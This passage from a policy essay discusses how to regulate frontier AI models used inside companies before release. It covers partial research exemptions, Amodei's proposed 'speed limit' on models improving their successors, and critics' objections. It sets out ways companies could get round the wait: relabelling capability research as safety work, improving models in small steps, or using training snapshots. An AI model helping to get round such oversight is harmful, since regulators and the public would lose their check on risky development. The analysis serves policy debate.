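A conditional exemption still removes either all of a researcher's duties or none of them. A partial exemption lifts only the duties that make little sense during research. The developer would not have to publish a report on an unfinished model, but would still have to protect the model's weights and tell the regulator about serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already work roughly like this, since the only duty they delay until release is publishing a report on a new model.

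The main advantage of a partial exemption is that it makes the research label less valuable. A company that can escape every duty by calling a model "research" has reason to pay lawyers to defend the label. If the exemption only spares it a public report, the company gains some secrecy but must still secure the weights and report a break-in. The prototype's developer, whose research is genuine, has the same duties as the company stretching the word "testing".

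A company can still game the content of its reports by deciding that an event was not quite an incident, or by sending a summary with nothing useful in it. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could ask for the underlying test results as well as summaries. They also list possible penalties, including a ban on releasing models until the company shows that its in-house work complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal model can do. The ban would do little against a company that had no plans to release anything. All of these penalties depend on detecting violations, so Kwon and Casper consider protection for whistleblowers essential.

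Researchers face a modest burden. Logging every action of an AI agent takes storage and staff time, and strict protection of model weights can stop a scientist from taking a model to a colleague at another institution. A size threshold would exempt the student from both requirements.

### Amodei's plan for work inside laboratories

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for federal legislation that would apply well before release. The essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), sets out five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

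Under the proposal described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), a developer would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one in-house, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

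Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Patel (2026) says in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the wait could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later.

Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the student and the evaluator could continue. The prototype and the model "in testing" would need risk assessments, and the coding agent would have to wait. The institute is a harder case because it has a frontier model but is not a company.

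Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", according to the pledge quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety and security work can still use the model during that time, according to Parekh.

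So the wait contains a purpose test, and like all such tests, it can let through work that also serves another purpose. A team could use the new model to find errors in training code and call this safety work, even though the corrected code would also produce a more capable successor. The problem will grow as models work more independently. Anthropic says its agents can already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents, so a person may not see what each piece of work was for.

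A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, so that none was "significantly" better than the last, or by using early snapshots of a model during training, since the wait starts only when training ends. The embedded evaluators would be the best check on this, because they could see which models staff were using and for what. Without them, a legally required wait would be nearly unenforceable.

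### Too short, too strict or aimed at the wrong stage

Häggström finds the 14-day pledge hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical capability level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would come to about a year to a year and a half, assuming that companies could not use the time for something else that speeds up their research. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Häggström's objection is a good one against the voluntary pledge but weaker against the proposed law.

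Patel supports a legal wait but would also bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for customers is also too dangerous to design the next model, and that users would discover faults the company had missed. Companies could take as long as they needed to work on safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do AI research.

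Patel's rule would reverse the usual stage test, giving companies a reason to hurry release where most laws give them a reason to delay it. It would be a strong remedy for the year in testing, and compliance would be easy to check because release is public. It also responds to a trend. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A law that began at release would not apply to those models during the pause.

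But Patel overstates the case in claiming that every problem with public release is also a problem with in-house use. Releasing a model lets millions of strangers try to misuse it, while a company can choose and watch its own staff. A model might be safe enough for fifty supervised engineers and still too dangerous to sell. Under Patel's rule, the company would have to release it anyway or stop using it for research, and competition would push companies towards release. Giving outside evaluators 90 days with the model would provide some of the scrutiny that release brings, with less risk.

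Others object to giving the government a veto at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, prefers to rely on product liability. Sacks was responding in September to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Product liability makes a company pay when something it has supplied injures someone, so it works better for released models than for the coding agent, which the company never supplies to anyone.

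The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the risks are real but considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate them, which is a practical problem for any rule that lets officials block a training run. One alternative, which Lawfare says officials in the executive branch are actively considering, is a self-regulatory body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. The industry's own experts would know where to look for in-house risks, but they would also have an interest in finding few of them. Critics therefore worry that companies would capture the body, while others expect it to produce stifling rules.

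Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, argues that a verification problem makes frontier AI development different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. This objection is strongest internationally, because an American regulator can put evaluators inside an American company but has no comparable way to check a Chinese one. Stanton reports that Amodei would address the fear of China catching up by combining domestic rules with tighter export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights. These measures might preserve the American lead during a 90-day wait, but this answer is less convincing if the waits grow much longer.

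Some people also suspect Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticised a leaked draft bill from the company in October because it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei wrote in the November essay that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A floor would leave the states' duties on in-house work in place.

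Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass and that Republicans are unlikely to supply the votes to override a veto.
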